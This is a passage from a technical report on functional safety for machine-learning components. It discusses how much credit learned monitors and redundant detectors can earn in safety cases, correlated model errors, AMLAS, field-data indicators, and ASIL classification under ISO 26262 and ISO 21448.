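| Harmless error, no alarm | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous error, alarm in time | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous error, alarm too late | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Dangerous error, no alarm | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **15** | **10** | **130** |

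The last column shows no loss for dangerous errors because an injury would have interrupted those cycles anyway. The safety gain is (15 − 10) / 1,000 = 0.005, the residual hazard is 10 / 1,000 = 0.010, and the availability cost is 130 / 1,000 = 0.130.

The monitor detects 90 of the network's 100 errors, but injuries fall only from 15 to 10. This is a risk reduction factor of 1.5, not the 10 that someone might claim from the detection score alone. Most of the detected errors were harmless, for example because the person the network overlooked was out of the arm's reach. In five other detected cases, the alarm came too late to stop the arm. Catching the remaining harmless errors would raise the detection score further without preventing any more injuries.

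Guerin and colleagues found a similar gap in a driving simulator. They ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars and an emergency brake relies on a trained detector to identify the pedestrian. The simulations included disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The monitor used two conventional checks, one for low contrast and one for objects that suddenly appear or disappear. Measured on detection errors, it had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065, so it removed about three-quarters of the measured hazard. However, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's driving time by 80%, because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

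Without the monitor, about 15% of the runs, or about eight, would have ended in an accident. The monitor prevented four of these accidents, but the proportion prevented is uncertain because the numbers are so small. The simulation also assumed that the car could stop instantly, which favours the monitor.

In another of their tests, a drone has to choose an emergency landing site from a picture, and the monitor examines each candidate more closely. The monitor removed about four-fifths of the hazard when measured on individual candidates, but about a third when measured on where the drone finally landed. Sometimes it rejected a good site when no other was available, and the drone then opened its parachute wherever it was, so the safety gain for such a picture can be negative.

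### Do separately trained models fail on the same inputs?

A second trained model is most useful if it gets right what the first gets wrong. In another of their five designs, Morikawa and Matsubara aim for this by using three or more trained components, developed by different teams with different models and data, or with different inputs. They compare a simultaneous error in these components to three independent hardware faults, a combination so unlikely that ISO 26262 requires no measure against it. They do not lower each component's integrity level because of the extra components, except under a splitting rule that ISO 26262 provides for cars.

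In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested how much a second detector adds. They drove a simulated car through a town, recorded 2,000 images from its centre camera, and ran seven trained object detectors on them. For each combination of detectors, they calculated *coverage*, roughly the share of detection results that at least one detector got right.

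| Detectors | Coverage | Left uncovered | All detectors right |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 81% | 19% | 81% |
| With YOLOv5n, from the same family | 84% | 16% | 75% |
| With FCOS, a different design | 92% | 8% | 73% |
| Five different designs | 96% | 4% | 63% |

The detector from the same family left about four-fifths of the original error rate uncovered, and the one with a different design left about two-fifths. These figures correspond to risk reduction factors of about 1.25 and 2.5, and the five designs together reach about 4.4. Even these factors are optimistic, because coverage assumes that the system always picks the right answer when one detector has it. Coverage also counts both false detections and missed objects.

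Detectors with different designs also disagree more often. The two YOLO detectors contradict each other on about 9% of results, while YOLOv8n and FCOS do so on about 19%. If the monitor stopped the car at every disagreement, it would stop it about twice as often with YOLOv8n and FCOS, the better pair.

Using five cameras with the same detector raised coverage from 81% to 90%, but the standard accuracy score for the combined detections fell from 0.522 to 0.387, even when the system accepted every object that any camera reported. The side cameras see objects in slightly different places, and all results were measured against the centre view. A real system could correct for some of this offset.

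Older experiments in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) separate the effects of data and design. The researchers trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in small photographs. They measured the correlation between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks always fail together. The correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs when both networks learned from the same pictures, and fell to about 0.58 and 0.65 when each had its own. Adding a layer to one network, or starting training from different random values, made hardly any difference.

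For the letters, these correlations mean that when one network fails, the other also fails in about 74% of cases with shared data and 62% with separate data. In the gas-leak example, a detector was not good enough if it missed more than half of the leaks that got past the shutdown. Detector design mattered more in Nagao and Machida's test, probably because their detectors came from different families, whereas the earlier networks differed by only one layer.

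The same experiments show why combining two kinds of monitor may help less than expected. The researchers sorted the test pictures into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For photographs, the two networks' errors had a correlation of at least 0.99 in the most certain group and at most 0.36 in the least certain. So when both networks were very sure and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. Neither a confidence threshold nor a second network would have caught most of these errors, though they were presumably rare.

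Developers can train networks to fail on different inputs, but this can make them less accurate. A moderate penalty for shared errors raised the pair's combined accuracy on letters from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. Showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different angle also gave correlations below 0.3 and less accurate networks. The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to physically different sensors such as cameras, lidar and radar, a combination that would interest most car makers.

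Larger models do not seem to avoid this problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second collection with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. If this also holds for other kinds of model, replacing both the model and its monitor with better ones could reduce the number of errors while increasing the share that the monitor misses.

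A majority vote among models may add little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. The best model alone scored 90.5%, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Person detection is very different from question answering, and errors are probably harder to catch by comparing detectors. Two wrong answers to a question may differ, which would alert a monitor that compares them, but two detectors that miss the same person both report an empty floor. Shared inputs add to the difficulty, as *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found when it compared models that used overlapping information about houses.

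### Changed conditions and updated models

Developers usually set a learned monitor's threshold on development data, and the monitor's performance can change when conditions do. Guerin and colleagues tested this with a small network that labelled 79% of ordinary photographs correctly. They built two monitors from the training pictures, one using signals from inside the network and the other using an autoencoder, and set both to reject the most unusual 30% of those pictures. They then changed the brightness of the test pictures.

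One can calculate from the three published measures how often each monitor rejected right and wrong predictions. The autoencoder monitor rejected 57% of the wrong ones and 45% of the right ones. The monitor that used the network's own signals rejected 23% of each, so it was no better than rejecting predictions at random. The autoencoder monitor did much better when the researchers measured only how well it recognised the altered pictures. These were simple monitors on a small network, and newer ones may do better, but a developer who had tested only whether the monitors recognised unfamiliar pictures would not have found that they were poor at telling wrong predictions from right ones.

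ECSS distinguishes two kinds of change during operation. In *data drift*, the inputs change, for example when an ageing image sensor produces darker images with less contrast. A monitor that checks for unfamiliar inputs may detect this, but it may also perform worse if it uses the same camera. In *behaviour drift*, the right response to an input changes. If one of a spacecraft's engines fails, a controller trained with all engines working may steer wrongly even though its inputs look familiar. An out-of-distribution detector would not be expected to raise an alarm in this case, but a rule that limits the spacecraft's rotation still works.

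Updating the model can also weaken an unchanged monitor. Guérin and colleagues define the ideal monitor as one that rejects exactly the inputs on which a particular model fails. An updated model will probably fail on different inputs, so its ideal monitor will differ too. This follows from their definition, but they did not test it by updating a model.

Suppose a model makes 100 dangerous errors in 10,000 situations and the monitor catches 90, which leaves 10. Retraining reduces the errors to 40, mostly by correcting mistakes on blurred pictures. The monitor was good at recognising blurred pictures, so it catches only 20 of the remaining 40. The new model makes fewer than half as many dangerous errors as the old one, but the number that get past the monitor doubles from 10 to 20.

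A conventional speed monitor does not have this weakness, because it enforces the same limit whatever the planner has learned. Morikawa and Matsubara therefore estimate that developers who retrain a model paired with such a monitor need only run a new integration test, while those using redundant trained components must also test the retrained component itself. These estimates are the researchers' own rough ratings of effort and assume that the monitor was already independent.

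For updating a model in operation, ECSS recommends methods from ordinary software development. In a *shadow deployment*, the new model runs alongside the old one without controlling anything, and developers compare the results. In a *canary deployment*, the new model handles a small share of real cases, and that share grows if it performs well. A shadow deployment is safer for a monitored model because developers can count the new model's errors and check how many the monitor catches before anyone's safety depends on the new model.

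### How much credit a learned monitor can earn

ECSS takes the strict position and recommends, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML," because a common cause could disable both machine-learning components. Under this recommendation, a safety case would give no credit to a learned monitor that watches a learned model. A somewhat milder version would allow the monitor a small credit, at most the factor of 10 that process plants allow for an ordinary control system.

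The evidence on shared errors supports this caution. In Nagao and Machida's test, a second detector provided a gain of at most about 2.5 times for YOLOv8n, even on optimistic assumptions. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* shows mathematically that an error correlation of just 0.01 limits the gain from a second network to a factor of about 100, and the lowest correlations for its ordinary pairs were more than 50 times as high. The researchers also calculate that, for a self-driving car that has to be safer than a human driver, proving that two networks are nearly independent would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

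Supporters of giving learned monitors more credit can reply that a safety case does not have to prove independence. The main model's errors are common, so a tester can collect them and count how many the monitor catches. By the earlier calculation, catching 29 out of 29 supports a miss rate below 10%, and catching 299 out of 299 supports one below 1%. This test measures the conditional miss rate directly, including the effect of any shared weakness that appears in the sample. It gives little evidence about weaknesses that do not appear there, so the sample must include the conditions in which both networks are likely to make errors.

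A narrow task makes such a sample easier to obtain. For example, a network might only check whether the laser scanner's window is dirty. The window is always at the same distance, the manufacturer can light it with a lamp, and testers can smear it with every kind of dirt that occurs in the factory. A conventional check can stop the machine if the lamp fails. The network has a different task and different training pictures from the person detector, and it could plausibly be credited with a factor of 10 or more. A second network that looks for people in the same camera image has none of these advantages.

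A monitor can also be more cautious than the model it watches. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that a neural network is unlikely to be safe enough by itself but might become so with a monitor. A monitor that rejects every input makes the network safe but useless. Short of that, a developer can give up some availability to catch more errors. This works for a robot arm that can stop at any time, but less well for the drone, which still has to land somewhere after the monitor has rejected every site.

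The permissive position becomes much harder to defend when the monitor carries a full integrity level in a busy machine. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest a formula from a technical specification for safety sensors, in which the probability of a correct result must be greater than

1 − L / D

where L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D the number of demands per hour. At SIL 2, L is 10⁻⁶. If people approach the robot ten times an hour, the monitor may fail on no more than one approach in ten million. Showing this by testing with 95% confidence would take about 30 million approaches without a failure.

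A developer could count only the main model's failures as demands on the monitor, but the model would then have to meet integrity requirements, which the monitor was added to avoid. If the model handles 99% of approaches correctly, the monitor faces one demand every ten hours, and its permitted failure rate rises to one in 100,000. The safety case then relies on the model to reduce demands on the monitor by a factor of 100.

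Where no conventional method can recognise the danger, refusing all credit to learned monitors leaves only coarser protection, such as a scanner that stops the arm for a dropped box as well as for a person. ECSS is less strict than its slogan suggests. It mentions a second trained model as an option for the lunar lander, though it prefers a conventional algorithm. Its list of building blocks for a safety cage includes a check for unfamiliar data. It also expects that better verification methods will eventually allow some trained functions to operate without a cage.

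Monitors with a narrow task and few demands therefore have the strongest case for more credit, especially if they use a different sensor from the model. For a monitor that has to recognise people in an open scene, a low single-digit factor is easier to defend on present evidence. A larger claim would need tests on the main model's actual failures, repeated after every update to either network. A claim above a factor of 10 would also require the monitor to meet the development rules for an integrity level.

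## Recording the classification in a safety case

The safety case has to record a learned detector's classification and the claims that follow from it. Years after installation, someone may retrain the network, move the camera or test the other equipment less often. They will need to know whether the safety case relies on the detector, and the engineers who decided this may have left. A label such as "additional safety measure" is not enough, because it leaves open whether the risk would be tolerable without the detector.

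### Two arguments for the same gas detector

The infrared gas detector can have either role. The plant needs it when the shutdown system's PFDavg is 0.002, but not when more frequent tests have lowered the PFDavg to 0.0005.

In the first case, the credit of 2 from the earlier calculation is slightly too low, because leaks alone would then cause 0.0001 injuries a year. That is the plant's whole limit, which leaves no allowance for injuries from false closures of the valve. If the detector misses at most 40% of the leaks that get past the shutdown (a credit of 2.5), leaks cause at most 0.0002 × 0.4 = 0.00008 injuries a year. At one injury per 100,000 false closures, the remaining 0.00002 allows two false closures a year.

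| Part of the argument | Detector as protective measure | Detector as risk reducer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall claim | At most 0.0001 injuries a year from leaks and false closures | The same |
| Shutdown | PFDavg at most 0.002 | PFDavg at most 0.0005, with a test every three months |
| Credit for the detector | 2.5 | None: leaks cause 0.00005 injuries a year without it |
| Detection | Reports at least 60% of the leaks that get past the shutdown, within 40 seconds | No claim |
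| Evidence of detection | At most 4 misses in 21 staged leaks of this kind, plus development records | None needed |
| False closures | At most 2 a year | At most 5 a year |
| Independence | No shared sensor, valve or power supply; analysis of wind and other shared causes | The detector cannot delay or disable the shutdown |
| Conditions of use | Fixed camera position, clean lens, listed gases, tested version of the network | Staff keep up the shutdown tests and gas patrols that the calculation assumes |
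| Detector out of order | The plant stops or uses a substitute | The plant keeps running |

*Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) distinguishes arguments about the product from arguments about its development process. A protective measure needs both kinds. The staged leaks support the claim that the measure meets its failure target, but a credit of 2.5 is too small for SIL 1, so the safety case itself has to set the development rules, such as how developers collect training data and approve new versions.

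When the detector is classified as a risk reducer, the safety case no longer needs most claims about the network. Strong wind may then hide the gas from the camera and the shutdown's sensors at the same time without weakening the argument, because the shutdown's PFDavg already includes windy days. The remaining claims are that the detector does no harm and that the conventional protection stays as good as the calculation assumes.

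The limit on false closures is also easier to guarantee for a risk reducer. A conventional counter can disconnect the detector from its valve after five closures in a year, so nobody has to prove how often the network raises false alarms. A protective measure can't use such a counter, because disconnecting the detector would remove protection the plant needs.

### A fixed limit and a duty to improve

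The limit of 0.0001 injuries a year is one kind of risk acceptance criterion, and engineers can set such a limit in several ways. Under *minimum endogenous mortality*, a new product must add almost nothing to people's existing risk of death. Under the French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), it must be at least as safe as comparable technical systems. Under a *positive risk balance*, it must be safer than people doing the same work, so automated vehicles would have to cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers.

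The choice matters for an automated guided vehicle that carries material through a factory and has to recognise when a worker waves it through. If no earlier machine could read such gestures, the manufacturer can compare the vehicle with forklift drivers instead of another technical system. It can then use that comparison to derive a limit, such as one false "go ahead" in every *N* cases where the worker gave no signal.

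The other kind of criterion, the duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable, has no fixed numerical limit because what is practicable changes with technology and cost. Neither criterion can replace the other. If the best available network misreads one stop sign in 200, its developers may have done everything practicable and still have an unsafe car. A network that meets its numerical limit may still make mistakes that a cheap change would prevent.

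The two criteria also need different evidence. To show that the vehicle meets the limit, testers need representative data that the developers have not used, and a stated confidence level. To show that the risk is as low as practicable, developers can record which improvements they tried and when further effort stopped producing reasonable gains. Keeping the two arguments separate makes it harder to present a long list of good practices as proof of a low failure rate.

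The safety case for a protective measure has to address both criteria. A risk reducer's detection rate matters only for the second criterion, which might require the plant with the better shutdown to keep the detector.

### How AMLAS passes requirements to a trained component

Once engineers know what the system needs from a detector, they have to turn this into requirements for the network and its data. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for this called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out its six stages, each with a template for the matching part of the safety case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate them with a self-driving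 car that has to recognise stop signs:

1. *Scoping.* Engineers start from how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, and take account of the frame rate and braking distance. They require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, to report a non-existent one in less than 1% of frames, and to locate signs to within 1.2 metres.
2. *Requirements for the model.* They translate this into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that reflects missed, false and misplaced detections. The model must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, and hidden or damaged signs.
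3. *Data.* They specify what the data must contain. In the example, the pictures come from Germany, so developers remove signs that do not exist on British roads. They also add synthetic pictures because too few show heavy rain.
4. *Training.* Developers train many models, choose one with a good balance between missed and false detections, and record their reasons.
5. *Verification.* Testers use data that the developers have not seen and that is deliberately difficult, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light.
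6. *Deployment.* Engineers repeat the tests on the car's own computer, which stores the model's parameters less precisely, and plan how to monitor the model in use.

The second stage can omit part of the original requirement. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs and never reports a false one has an average precision of about 0.90, but it misses twice as many signs as the first requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues therefore require developers to show that the chosen score satisfies all the original requirements. A safety case that includes only the score does not justify the credit given to the detector.

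The classification must be settled before engineers finish allocating requirements in the first stage of AMLAS. AMLAS assumes that the system's safety analysis has identified the right requirements for the component, and Hawkins and colleagues leave proof of this to the safety case for the whole system. They note that conventional backup equipment may reduce what the trained component must achieve. A team could therefore complete all six stages without noticing that the allocated credit was too low or that the system needed no credit at all.

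If the team classifies the gas detector as a protective measure, it would set requirements in the first stage on both missed leaks and false closures. For a risk reducer, it would only limit false closures and prohibit the detector from interfering with the shutdown. If the team reclassifies the detector as a protective measure during verification, it has to return to the first stage, because the training data may contain hardly any leaks in strong wind.

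### Recording reasons for doubt

When a safety case lists only supporting evidence, it is hard to see what could overturn the classification. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) of the consultancy Adelard, writing for the British defence laboratory Dstl, recommend recording *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the claim that does not show it is false.

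Suppose the safety case claims that the gas detector misses at most 40% of the leaks that get past the shutdown. Records showing that it missed six of the last ten such leaks would be a rebutting defeater. Evidence that testers staged the test leaks with a gas that is easier to see in infrared than the plant's own would be an undercutting defeater. The team could respond to the second defeater by repeating the tests with the plant's gas or by limiting the claim to the gas it tested.

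Bloomfield and colleagues apply defeaters to a template for a trained sensor with a safety monitor. The overall claim has three supporting claims: the sensor works as required, the monitor's checks (which they call *guards*) detect trouble, and a recovery action brings the system back to safety. A further claim explains why these three are enough together. The guards fall into the following types:

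- An *environment guard* checks the surroundings, for instance with a photocell that detects when it is too dark to fly a drone.
- A *health guard* looks for signs that the model is unstable. It might make small changes to the most influential parts of the input and check whether the output changes too.
- A *behaviour guard* is an envelope check on the system's inputs and outputs.

The template uses machine learning only in the sensor, because the argument requires more confidence in the guards than in the sensor. In this report's terms, the guards and the recovery action are protective measures. The sensor's role depends on whether the safety case also assumes a limit on the sensor's errors.

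At workshops, specialists collected defeaters for this design. One is that the sensor and a guard may perform poorly in the same situations. Designers can give the guard different input data and a separate computer, or accept some dependence and lower their confidence. Another defeater is that a guard that intervenes too often may make the wider system unsafe, so designers have to weigh false alarms against missed dangers across that system.

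Defeaters are just as useful for testing the claim that the plant does not need the detector. For example, the estimate of one leak in ten years may come from a period when the detector was already running, or staff may have stopped patrolling since it was installed. But a short list of defeaters is weak evidence that a claim is sound, because the team may have missed some. Bloomfield and colleagues say that how to find defeaters systematically and how to calculate the remaining confidence are open research topics.

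### How field data can confirm or withdraw credit

Operating records can show whether a protective measure still reduces risk as much as the safety case claims. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses the example of an aircraft that taxis itself, using a neural network to estimate its distance from the runway's centre line. Several *barriers* (the paper's word for measures that stop a chain of events from ending in an accident) keep the aircraft from running off the side of the runway. One disengages the network when the aircraft strays too far from the centre line.

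This barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, a success rate of 0.75. Suppose that operators later allow larger deviations before disengaging the network, so that aircraft clear the runway sooner. In four of the next ten taxi operations, the barrier fails to meet its original requirement. Denney and Pai combine the old and new results with a Bayesian update, which in this case simply adds up the successes and the trials:

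(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.714

The estimated probability of leaving the runway rises from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of 1.49. The risk category stays "low", so the change may still be acceptable. If operators also delay the emergency braking, the probability reaches 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the permitted level even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margins during apparently successful operation *practical drift*.

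Most of the first increase comes from the estimated frequency of hidden runway markings, which rises by a third, while the barrier's failure probability rises by only a seventh. The example also counts all six operations without a failure as successes for the barrier, although it records hidden markings only in the four where the barrier failed. If the other six placed no demand on the barrier, the estimate should be 24 / 36 = 0.67. An operator who counts operations without a demand as successes will therefore withdraw credit for the barrier too late.

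Denney and Pai recommend linking each barrier to *safety indicators*. An indicator consists of a measured quantity, a threshold and a period or number of operations. The indicator for the barrier in the example is at most two failures in ten taxi operations.

The gas plant's operators cannot wait for real cases, because a leak gets past the shutdown only once in 5,000 years. Instead, they could release a little gas in front of the camera once a month, in strong wind, and withdraw the detector's credit if it misses six or more of 12 releases. A detector that still missed one leak in five would lose its credit in only about 2% of years, whereas one that missed 60% would lose it in about 84%. A year with few misses would not justify a higher credit, because real leaks can occur where the operators never release test gas.

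### Counting the benefit of an uncredited component

A team that classifies the detector as a risk reducer does not have to prove its miss rate, provided nothing else in the safety case depends on the detector's benefit. The removal test exposes such dependence in the risk calculation, but the argument that further measures would cost too much can also depend on that benefit.

Suppose the plant with the better shutdown considers an extra gas sensor that would halve the shutdown's failures. Without the detector, the sensor would prevent 0.000025 injuries a year. If the team assumes that the detector already stops four in five of the leaks that get past the shutdown, the figure falls to 0.000005, and the team may reject the sensor as too expensive. That decision would rely on the detector, even though the plant meets its limit without it.

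An assessor can look for this error in three places. The first is the list of design decisions made since the detector was proposed, which the assessor should reconsider as if the detector did not exist. The second is the business case, where savings from fewer sensors, longer test intervals or fewer patrols suggest that the detector has replaced some protection. The third is the operating instructions, which are often the quickest to check. If staff have to stop the plant whenever the detector is out of order, someone is probably relying on it.

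### When operators come to depend on an aid

The classification can also become wrong without anyone editing the safety case. Hawkins and colleagues warn that engineers allocating requirements should allow for human factors such as *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automatic system too readily. If the detector has been right for months, an operator who is supposed to back it up may stop looking for leaks.

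Suppose staff patrol the plant with portable gas sensors and find two in three leaks while still too small to hurt anyone. The calculation's figure of one dangerous leak in ten years depends on these patrols. After the plant installs the camera, staff gradually stop patrolling, and dangerous leaks become three times as frequent. With the better shutdown, harm rises to 0.3 × 0.0005 = 0.00015 injuries a year, which is above the limit. The plant now needs the detector, although the safety case still classifies it as a risk reducer.

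Accident records would probably not reveal this for decades. The plant could instead compare patrol logs from before and after the installation, and count how often staff find a small leak before the camera does. It could also run drills with the camera's display switched off and extra staff on site, and measure how long operators take to respond. If staff relax a measure, the plant should follow Denney and Pai's rule for their barrier and keep counting failures against the original requirement, because a relaxed requirement would hide the change.

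If the checks reveal hidden reliance, the plant can bring back the patrols, improve the conventional shutdown or reclassify the detector as a protective measure. Reclassifying it requires the evidence in the middle column of the table of arguments, because changing only the label would leave the plant relying on an unproven miss rate.

### Events that should reopen the classification

The safety case should state who is responsible for reviewing the classification and which events trigger a review. For the gas detector, these events could be:

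| Event | What to check first |
|---|---|
| Technicians test the shutdown less often, or the plant removes a sensor | Whether the plant still meets its limit without the detector |
| Developers retrain the network or change its alarm threshold | Missed leaks and false closures, for the new version |
| The detector gains control of another valve or pump | The harm that its worst output could cause |
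| The plant handles a new gas, or moves to a windier site | Leak frequency, and the failure rates of both systems |
| Staff numbers, patrols or operating instructions change | Hidden reliance on the detector |
| An indicator crosses its threshold, or a near miss occurs | The claim that the result contradicts |

A review may also have to go back to the list of hazards. Paterson and colleagues report that a decision aid for diagnosing prostate cancer could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue. A score that counts only correct classifications would record this as a success. The designers had not foreseen the problem, and its discovery in use led to a new look at the original hazard analysis.

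Leaving a system unchanged can also be dangerous, so Bloomfield and colleagues advise weighing the risk of an update against the risk of keeping a version with a known flaw. They add that a change to a trained component may require more protection in the guards. If a review casts doubt on the credit given to a detector the plant relies on, the plant should follow its rule for an out-of-order detector until the review is complete.

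## Road vehicles and trains

A gas plant can shut down while its detector is out of order, but in most cars the fallback for a learned pedestrian detector is the driver, who can brake when the detector misses someone. The safety case therefore relies on the detector mainly when no one is driving.

### How ISO 26262 sets an ASIL

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Engineers list how a function can go wrong, such as braking without cause, and the driving situations in which this could hurt someone. They then rate each combination on three scales.

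| Rating | Severity of the harm | Exposure: how often the situation occurs | Controllability: how many people could avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | At least 90% |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% |
| 4 | – | On almost every drive | – |

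The standard assigns the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from a table, but adding the three ratings gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Any lower sum means QM ("quality management"), for which the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough.

To set the exposure rating, engineers assume that the component malfunctions and estimate how often this would coincide with a dangerous situation. The rating does not depend on how often the component fails, so a good detector and a poor one get the same ASIL if they do the same job in the same car.

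### Emergency braking with and without a driver

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, analysed the hazards of SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that uses a trained pedestrian detector and runs in a driving simulator. They rate missing a pedestrian as very high in severity but also very high in controllability, because the driver can still brake. They rate braking for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking") as high in severity, with no chance for the driver to counteract it.

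These ratings are in words and omit exposure. The table shows one plausible translation into ISO 26262's numbers, first for a car with a driver and then for a driverless taxi in a city.

| Failure | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian, with driver | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | QM |
| Ghost braking, with driver | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Missed pedestrian, no driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
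| Ghost braking, no driver | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | ASIL C |

When a human is driving, a detector's failure to see a pedestrian matters only if the car is about to hit someone, which most drivers experience a few times a year at most. Ghost braking, or braking without cause, matters whenever another car is following closely, which happens on almost every drive. The same detector can therefore need ASIL C for ghost braking and no ASIL for failing to brake.

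This agrees with the removal test. If the manufacturer removes the detector, the driver has the same task as in any car without emergency braking, so the detector is only a risk reducer. But its wrong output can cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened, as with lane assistance in the European Commission's guidelines, so it needs an integrity requirement.

The QM rating is the least certain entry in the table. It assumes a controllability of 1, which means that at least 99% of drivers would brake in time, yet manufacturers fit emergency braking because some drivers do not. With a controllability of 2, missing a pedestrian would be rated ASIL A. The rating would also have to rise if drivers paid less attention because they expected the car to brake.

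Without a driver, nobody in the taxi can step in when the detector misses a pedestrian. Exposure also rises, because the taxi has to slow down for people on almost every trip instead of only in emergencies. If no other system in the taxi brakes for pedestrians, the detector is now a protective measure at ASIL D, even though its camera and network are unchanged. The ASIL for ghost braking stays the same because the danger comes from the cars behind.

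### Splitting an ASIL between two channels

Very few developers would claim that a trained network meets ASIL D. ISO 26262 permits an alternative called *ASIL decomposition*. If two independent channels can each fulfil a safety requirement, engineers may develop one or both to a lower level than the requirement's own. The original level is written in brackets, as in ASIL B(D).

| Original level | Permitted splits |
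|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

Suppose a driverless shuttle has an ASIL D requirement to stop for people in its path. A lidar (a laser distance sensor) with hand-written software stops the shuttle for any object ahead. A neural network also stops the shuttle when it recognises a pedestrian in camera images. The manufacturer chooses the last split for ASIL D, with the lidar channel at D(D) and the network at QM(D).

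Without the network, the lidar channel still stops the shuttle and meets ASIL D, so the network is a risk reducer and its miss rate does not appear in the argument. In a B(D) + B(D) split, the network would be a protective measure at ASIL B, because neither channel would be dependable enough alone.

Engineers have to show that the two channels are independent, to the standard of the original level. As with any monitor, they look for common-cause and cascading failures. In the D(D) + QM(D) split, the main concern is that the network might disturb the lidar channel, for instance by filling a shared memory or overloading a shared processor. Anything both channels need, such as the brakes, must meet ASIL D. The split does not change the targets for random hardware failures. In the B(D) + B(D) split, a pedestrian whom both channels overlook is as serious as a shared power failure. Two trained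 networks would rarely qualify as independent, because separately trained models often make the same mistakes.

A small design change can make the safety requirement depend on the QM channel again, even though the lidar channel keeps its D(D) label. For example, if passengers complain that the shuttle stops for plastic bags, an engineer might let the network overrule the lidar when the network recognises a bag. If the network then mistakes a crouching child for a bag, the shuttle will not stop.

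The split also covers only the requirement to stop for people. A second channel that can apply the brakes makes ghost braking more likely, because either channel can trigger it. If the requirement against ghost braking is ASIL C, the QM network must not be able to command full braking by itself. The designers could limit it to gentle braking, or allow it to brake hard only when a conventional radar confirms that an object is there. A radar failure would then keep the network from braking hard, which is acceptable as long as the safety case does not rely on the network.

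### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

A lidar developed perfectly to ASIL D can still have a beam that passes above a person lying on the road. The sensor and software have not malfunctioned, but the design is inadequate for the situation. ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers such *functional insufficiencies*.

Borg and colleagues describe the standard's process as a loop. Engineers first ask whether the function could cause unreasonable harm while working as intended. If so, they look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or an unusual posture, and change the function until its response is acceptable. They test it in known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones, add any they find to the known list, and estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet more. The standard covers foreseeable misuse by drivers but not deliberate attacks.

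ISO 21448 is usually the more important standard for a trained detector, since most of the detector's misses occur while hardware and software work correctly. It can also overturn the result of an ASIL split. Suppose the shuttle's camera network recognises people lying on the road and the lidar does not. The network is QM under ISO 26262, but under ISO 21448 it is a protective measure for this scenario, because the risk is tolerable only with the network in place. The removal test therefore has to cover both what the remaining channel can perceive and how dependable it is. The manufacturer could add a lower lidar beam, which would make the network a risk reducer again.

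### ISO/PAS 8800 and the stop-sign detector

Neither standard explains in detail how to develop a trained component that does carry a safety requirement. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends both to AI, adapting ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also applies to some AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance.

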